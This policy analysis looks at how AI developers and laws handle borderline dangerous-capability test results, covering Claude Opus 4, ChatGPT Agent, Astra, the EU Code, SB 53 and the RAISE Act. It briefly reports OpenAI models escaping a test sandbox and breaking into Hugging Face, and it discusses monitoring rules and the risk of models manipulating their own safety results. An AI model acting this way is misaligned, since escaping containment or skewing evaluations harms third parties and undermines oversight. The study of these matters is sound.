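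Fixed lists have a related weakness. The agency initially checks only that a REACH registration is complete, not that its data are good. A company can therefore formally meet the requirement with poor studies, and may be selling the substance long before anyone examines their quality.

Regulators can address much of this problem while keeping a fixed standard. They can keep the tasks secret, draw a fresh sample for each test, and count every attempt instead of only the best one. They can also reserve the right to reopen a case on specified kinds of new evidence. These should include a jump in performance like the one GPT-4 Turbo made with better software, but not a general feeling that the technology has advanced.

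An open standard has the opposite problem, because a regulator that keeps ordering tests until a model fails one will nearly always get a failure eventually. Even a model with a true score of 44% has only about a one-in-three chance of passing the 425-task test five times in a row. The regulator may be acting in good faith, since each request looks like ordinary diligence.

Governments can also use open-ended standards for other purposes. The Commission wrote its 2000 Communication partly to stop countries from using precaution as disguised protectionism. Europe soon faced much the same accusation over genetically modified crops. According to *European Communities Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, the countries that complained to the WTO alleged that Europe had stopped granting approvals until it could agree on a stricter system. They also objected to delays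 for individual products and to national bans on products that were acceptable under Europe's own rules. In 2006 the panel found that a general moratorium had existed and had caused undue delay.

An AI regulator might favour domestic companies in a similar way, or large developers might lobby for tests that smaller rivals cannot afford. A test of 6,760 expert-written tasks would inconvenience the richest companies but could keep a small one out of the market.

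Which danger is worse depends partly on whether the regulator can undo a mistake. If a model runs only on the developer's own servers, a regulator that discovers the developer gamed the test can order the company to add safeguards or withdraw the model. The regulator cannot recall a model whose weights anyone can download, so it has good reason to set a stricter standard and demand more tests before such a release, though it should still fix both in advance.

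## How developers and laws have handled borderline results since 2025

So far, developers have made most decisions about borderline models themselves, and several times they have treated a model as if it had the dangerous capability. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did it with ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 and a model called Astra in August 2026. Laws in Europe and the United States now cover such decisions, though they mostly let the developer choose the standard.

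### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic already had a rule for borderline results when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that a model needed stronger safeguards if it had reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far" below one. The relevant threshold resembled the lowest biological one in the company's current policy, but also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan gave the example of a novice terrorist who could make a much more destructive weapon with the model's help.

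Some of the evidence came from a small trial. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. *Primers • Claude 4*, a summary of the published results, reports that the internet group scored 25% and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, each plus or minus 13 points. The ratio between the scores was 2.53, below the 2.8 that Anthropic had set as the limit for acceptable risk.

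With the internet group at 25%, the other group would have needed 70% to reach the limit, so the model fell 7 points short. In groups this small, such a gap means little. If the 13 points are a 95% margin, there is roughly a 36% chance that the true ratio was above 2.8. If they are a standard error, the chance is about 43%, and if they are the spread of individual scores in groups of nine, about 29%. (These rough figures assume a flat prior and a bell-shaped distribution for the logarithm of the ratio.)

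The limit was also unreliable. Scores can't exceed 100%, so a ratio of 2.8 would have been impossible if the internet group had scored above 36%, which is within the 13-point margin. And the trial tested written plans, which may be weak evidence of whether anyone could carry them out.

Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that Anthropic released at the same time, had a ratio of 1.70. Anthropic judged that it was not close to the threshold and left it under the older safeguards. The cutoff for "sufficiently far" therefore lay somewhere between 1.70 and 2.53, but the rule did not specify where.

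The trial was only one reason for the decision. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that outside testers found Claude Opus 4 qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. It also says that the company had decided after its previous release to put the stronger safeguards on its next frontier model, whether or not it had found them necessary, so that it could have them ready early and learn from using them. Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, quote Anthropic's description of the step as "precautionary and provisional" and ask how the company reached its conclusion. Part of the answer is that it decided before it had the evidence, which is easier to defend when the precaution is mild.

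This remedy was fairly mild. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check users' questions and the model's answers and block a narrow class of content, at first only about biological weapons. Vetted users can get exemptions. More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights, including limits on how fast data can leave the computers that hold them, so a thief would need a long time to copy such a large file. Anthropic expected computing costs to rise moderately and the classifiers to wrongly block some questions.

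Eight days before the release, however, the company had narrowed the security standard it was about to apply. According to its log of policy changes, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard had to cover. The earlier footnote had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may have been, but a standard fixed in advance protects the public less if the developer can amend it about a week before it applies.

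Anthropic said it was still evaluating Claude Opus 4 and might remove the safeguards if the model turned out to be below the threshold, but it set no date for finishing the evaluation. Stronger models soon made the question moot, and in its 2026 policy the company promises to maintain or improve the safeguards. As with Europe's hormone ban, a provisional measure became a lasting one, although in this case the danger had plausibly grown in the meantime.

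Anthropic still describes itself as "treating" a later model, Claude Opus 5, as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons, but not as able to help design new ones. One of its reasons for keeping the same safeguards is that Claude Opus 5 poses no more risk in this area than Claude Mythos 5, another recent model. Such comparisons are quick, but over a long series of models, small increases in risk can add up to a large one without being noticed. The separate threshold for new weapons guards against this only if Anthropic keeps testing each model directly against that threshold.

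### ChatGPT Agent and Astra

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. OpenAI treated the model as having "High" capability in biology, which roughly means that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In the system card, the safety report that comes with a model, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence the model could do this and called its decision a precautionary approach. It trained the model to refuse more requests, ran classifiers and monitors on its conversations, and prepared to act against users who tried to get around these safeguards. A month later, it gave almost the same reason for treating GPT-5 as High.

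Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards in the absence of proof, while OpenAI described its decision as a choice, so it could presumably have chosen otherwise. OpenAI says that under its framework, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management can accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the result.

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each capability threshold in its tests, so that a warning comes before the model is dangerous. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had enough technical knowledge to reach the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This approach is close to the margin-of-safety version of the precautionary principle, except that reaching the alert threshold leads first to more testing and preparation.

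The Astra case is more recent and better documented. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level. A model is at that level if, without human help at each step, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every degree of severity in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had rated every earlier model High or lower.

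OpenAI described the risk only as possible, but it had positive evidence, because Astra had done much better than its predecessors. The company paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules. It also began to monitor all of Astra's work with software tools. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak, who was proud that "we are erring on the side of caution". A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

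The burden of the precaution is hard to measure because OpenAI was also responding to an accident. In a separate cyber test with reduced safeguards, other OpenAI models had escaped from their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After that incident, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. The new monitoring also covers other powerful models and, according to OpenAI, uses about 20% as much computing power as what it monitors. A significant number of Astra tasks were still on hold in mid-August.

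OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The company had monitored only the work it considered riskiest. It wrongly judged that this activity did not need a precaution, a false negative that a more accurate test of Astra would not have prevented.

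The new monitoring system includes a small precautionary rule. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts OpenAI's safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This burden of proof is as strict as in any strong precautionary principle, but the rule is workable because it has a definite trigger and a deadline, and because stopping one task does little harm.

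On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on a test of its ability to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because earlier exposure to the test material might have inflated that score, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. While taking it, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system, starting from an ordinary user's account.

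In this case, deciding against the developer was correct, and a few weeks of further testing settled the question. Questions like this are easier to settle in cyber than in biology, because an attack on a computer either works or fails and evaluators can find out within hours. Tests can also prove an ability much more easily than its absence. If Astra had been just below the threshold, 25 days would probably not have been enough to show it.

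Once Astra had crossed the threshold, OpenAI had to judge whether its safeguards were good enough for release, and it concluded that they were. It planned to give only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities at first. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who tried eight times would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. This overstates the danger, because real attempts are not independent and further filters and account checks back up the refusals. Still, it suggests that much depends on those filters and checks, and on a company's own judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable.

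### Anthropic's changing standard of evidence

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, used fixed tests with a safety buffer, intended to give a warning while a model would still need six times the scale to reach the dangerous ability. A year later, Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one area to establish that buffer, and that its methods could not predict the buffer with confidence. Some tests had also left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought these gaps posed minimal risk.

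A buffer like this is useful only if somebody can measure how far a model is from the threshold. Nobody could reliably convert a factor of six in scale into points on a biology test. The same problem would arise in the invented case if the regulator required the 44% model to be "one generation" below the 50% threshold.

The second version of the policy, in October 2024, replaced the buffer with a requirement that Anthropic make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from the threshold. Anthropic later applied this rule to Claude Opus 4. Under the rule, poor tests count against the developer, which can no longer benefit when a test misses a dangerous capability. But the case becomes harder to make as models improve, and some models below the threshold will need safeguards because nobody can show that they are below it.

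By February 2026 Anthropic had this difficulty with AI research as well as with biology. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating such research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It had already promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. These reports provided much of what the threshold would have required, whether or not a model had crossed it. When a remedy takes as little effort as writing a report, a developer can apply it without deciding whether the model has crossed the threshold. In November 2026 the company went further and declared the threshold for automated research met.

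The third version of the policy changed the question from whether a model has a dangerous ability, as in the 2024 rule, to whether people can misuse that ability despite the safeguards. In version 3.4, of July 2026, Anthropic recommends that any leading developer whose model reaches the lowest biological threshold make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights.

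The developer of the model that solved 66 of 150 tasks could then present evidence about its filters and security instead of arguing about 5 points of hidden ability, which it may never be able to disprove. A filter that stops every attack in a test may still miss a new kind, but developers can watch for such failures after release and fix them, whereas they can only guess at an ability that no test has revealed.

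Developers also need a stronger safety argument as the danger grows. Where the risk of sabotage by an AI system is "merely plausible", a developer may need only a simple argument that the system is incapable of it. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer will probably also need evidence about monitoring, restrictions and the system's tendencies. For models that can do much of the research behind their own safety assessments, Anthropic recommends very high standards of evidence, because the models might have manipulated the results.

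One footnote covers two ways to limit the work that any demand for evidence creates. A developer could submit one analysis for a broad category of models, which would avoid repeating the work for every release the way apple exporters to Japan had to repeat it for every variety. Whoever decides which developers must provide an analysis should also try to spare smaller ones unnecessary work.

The standard's main weakness is that Anthropic does not define "strong" by a probability, sample size or list of tests. Anthropic acknowledges that parties may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. The standard is therefore less definite than the 2.8 ratio, which outsiders could at least criticise. It is also not a commitment, since Anthropic will not promise to meet all of its recommendations for the industry if its competitors do not.

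### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic had hoped to use its thresholds to influence others as well as to govern its own models. When a model reached a threshold, the company would publish its evidence to persuade other developers and governments to act. This mostly failed, as Anthropic explained when it released the third version of its policy. Preset capability levels were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected, and its own uncertainty left it with "a weak external case" for joint action.

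Biology is its main example of this zone of ambiguity. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence than quick tests could give, but the results were ambiguous too. The published trial illustrates why, since its 153 novices were too few to reliably detect a doubling of the internet-only group's success rate. An 80% chance of detecting it would have required about 320 people in each group, four times as many as the trial had.

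Recruiting for such a trial would take longer, and the results of smaller trials already lag behind the newest models. If an older model clearly helped novices in a laboratory trial, a newer one probably does too, so that finding can support a precaution for years. A finding that the older model did not help is weak evidence about its successor, so it can justify lifting a precaution only briefly.

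Anthropic's complaint that uncertainty weakened its public case is partly convincing. Governments are reluctant to impose expensive measures when the company proposing them is unsure they are necessary. But the strength of evidence needed depends on the remedy. In the invented case, safeguards were justified at any probability of danger above 5%, while a ban needed 50%. Evidence that was good enough for Anthropic to put filters on its own model was surely good enough for a law requiring similar filters on similar models. Uncertainty better explains the lack of agreement on much more expensive measures, such as security that could keep out the most capable governments.

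The company also attributes the lack of joint action to a political climate hostile to regulation and to requirements too difficult for one developer to meet. Either might have prevented it even if the evidence of risk had been strong. In the same document, the company notes that California, New York and the European Union had begun to require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, despite the uncertainty. These laws suggest that governments will sometimes act without proof, though most of what they require is inexpensive.

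Actual incidents seem to have been more persuasive than borderline test results. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that the company's investigations of the Hugging Face break-in and similar events show why the whole industry needs stronger standards. It urges governments to adopt the safeguards that already have consensus and strengthen them later, rather than wait for perfect ones. This reasoning follows the weak precautionary principle, but OpenAI could make the case so forcefully only after a serious accident.

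### The EU Code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include help with weapons of mass destruction. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. The Code is the only one of the three legal texts here that mentions the precautionary principle by name. Its signatories recognise the principle's importance, particularly where scientific data are missing or too poor to allow a complete risk assessment yet. Under the Code, this means only that developers should consider trends in research and adoption when they identify risks.

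The Code's detailed rules require developers to define in advance what level of risk they accept, and to add a safety margin for uncertainty in their assessments and safeguards. They may proceed with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. Their testing methods must minimize under-elicitation and at least match what people who wanted to misuse the model could realistically do. These testing requirements would make it harder for a careless developer to pass by running its tests with little computing power.

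A signatory whose model scored 44% against a threshold of 50% would thus have to explain why a 6-point margin was enough. The signatory would choose the margin itself, but the EU's AI Office could question it. According to CIO Dive's summary of the Code, developers are responsible for reducing the risk and must keep technical documentation for EU officials to review.

The European Commission bears more of the burden of proof if it wants to overrule a developer. Under the AI Act, it can request safeguards after its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, and fine a developer that refuses. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The word "substantiated" suggests that the Commission would need to do more than point out that tests can miss things, much as the court in the *Pfizer* case required more than conjecture. A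 rerun in which the model solved 78 tasks would help substantiate the concern.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. The largest developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk and what safeguards they apply. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessment before releasing a new leading model, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law sets no capability threshold or standard of proof, and it gives the state no power to hold back a model over a borderline test result.

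The law does make a company's promises enforceable, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If the framework stated that borderline models get extra safeguards, a developer that released the 44% model without them could be in breach. If the framework said nothing about borderline results, the law would not require those safeguards. A company may also change its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. Developers therefore have some incentive to promise less, though having to publish changes may discourage them from weakening existing promises.

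New York's legislature first passed a stricter law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law, and the amended version, due to take effect in January 2027, dropped the prohibition. Even the original was not especially precautionary, because the state would have had to show that the risk was unreasonable. Sachs blames this kind of burden for crippling the regulation of chemicals.

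OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices match the requirements of California's law and the EU Code (OpenAI, 2026). The company says some of its internal practices go beyond current law. That is plausible for borderline results, since neither American law would have required it to delay Astra.

### Proposals from late 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic's chief executive have since proposed stricter rules for the whole industry. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any leading-edge training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Ideally, the documents would be safety cases, comprehensive, evidence-based arguments of the kind used in aviation and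 nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that AI safety cases can soon be as rigorous as those in aviation and nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of ability.

The rule would require developers to write the documents whatever the test results, even for a model that had solved only 5 of the 150 tasks. This avoids the dispute over whether 44% is close enough to 50%. The rule would also apply during training, when a developer can still change the model cheaply. How much it would protect the public depends on who reads the documents and whether that person can refuse permission to continue. If the reader checks only that the documents are complete, developers could submit poor evidence, as companies can when they register chemicals in Europe.

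A later proposal from OpenAI is closer to a strong precautionary principle. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an analysis from 1 December, OpenAI wants the industry to limit how far AI systems can exceed human abilities. At each threshold, a developer would have to show that it has adequate safeguards before going on. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI left open where the threshold should be and how a developer would pass the check, so the proposal does not yet specify how to treat a borderline result.

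In November, Amodei outlined five principles for American legislation:

- requirements to assess risk
- testing and auditing
- evaluators embedded in the companies, with access similar to an employee's
- speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement
- pacing the most advanced development

The first three are about producing better evidence. Embedded evaluators could be especially useful for borderline results, since they could see whether a developer had tested with a large enough budget and reported every attempt. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and Amodei notes that a White House accord recommends similar steps for other companies.

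Amodei recommends a speed limit in the form of a 60 to 90 day wait before a developer uses a leading model to build better ones. The wait would apply to every leading model, so nobody would have to establish that a particular one was dangerous, and it would end automatically. It would often be wasteful for harmless models, but developers would know its length in advance. Pacing, which would block models above a capability threshold until safety improves, is less definite because it still requires a way to tell which models are above the threshold.

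### How strong these rules are

The labels in the last column of the next table follow the earlier definitions. "Moderate" means that a rule permits or requires a limited precaution based on some evidence. As Ahteensuu would expect, several rules are strong in one respect and weak in another.

| Decision or rule | Trigger | Remedy | Who loses an unclear case | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | The developer cannot show that the model is far enough below the threshold | Filters and tighter security | The developer | Strong, with a mild remedy |
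| ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | A realistic possibility of danger | Filters and monitoring | The developer, by its own choice | Moderate |
| Astra, August 2026 | Strong preliminary test results | Safeguards and a partial pause | The developer, by its own choice | Moderate |
| Anthropic's advice to the industry, 2026 | The model reaches a capability threshold | Whatever a strong argument for safety requires | The developer | Strong, but voluntary |
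| EU Code of Practice | A systemic risk that the developer has identified | No release until the risk is acceptable | The developer, which also defines "acceptable" | Strong in form, moderate in practice |
| The Commission's power to request safeguards | A serious and substantiated concern | Safeguards | The Commission | Moderate |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | The size of the developer and its model | Publication of a safety framework | The state | Weak |
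| OpenAI's training proposal | Any leading-edge run with reinforcement learning | Safety documents before training continues | The developer | Strong, with an undefined standard |
| Amodei's speed limits | Any leading model | A wait of fixed length | The developer | Strong trigger, limited remedy |

These rules would lead to different outcomes for the model with 66 successes. In California, its developer could release it immediately unless the company's own framework did not allow it. Under Anthropic's 2024 rule, the model would need safeguards, because a 6-point gap is hardly "sufficiently far" when the test may understate the model's ability by 5 points. OpenAI's practice would probably also lead to safeguards, but only if its management agreed.

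In the three company decisions, the developer had the evidence, decided how to interpret it and could have changed its mind. It also had commercial reasons to keep the remedy short or cheap. An outside regulator would have less information and less reason to hurry. It would also face a developer that had lawyers and disagreed about how likely the model was to have hidden abilities. Neither the Claude Opus 4 decision nor the Astra delay tested a rule under those conditions.
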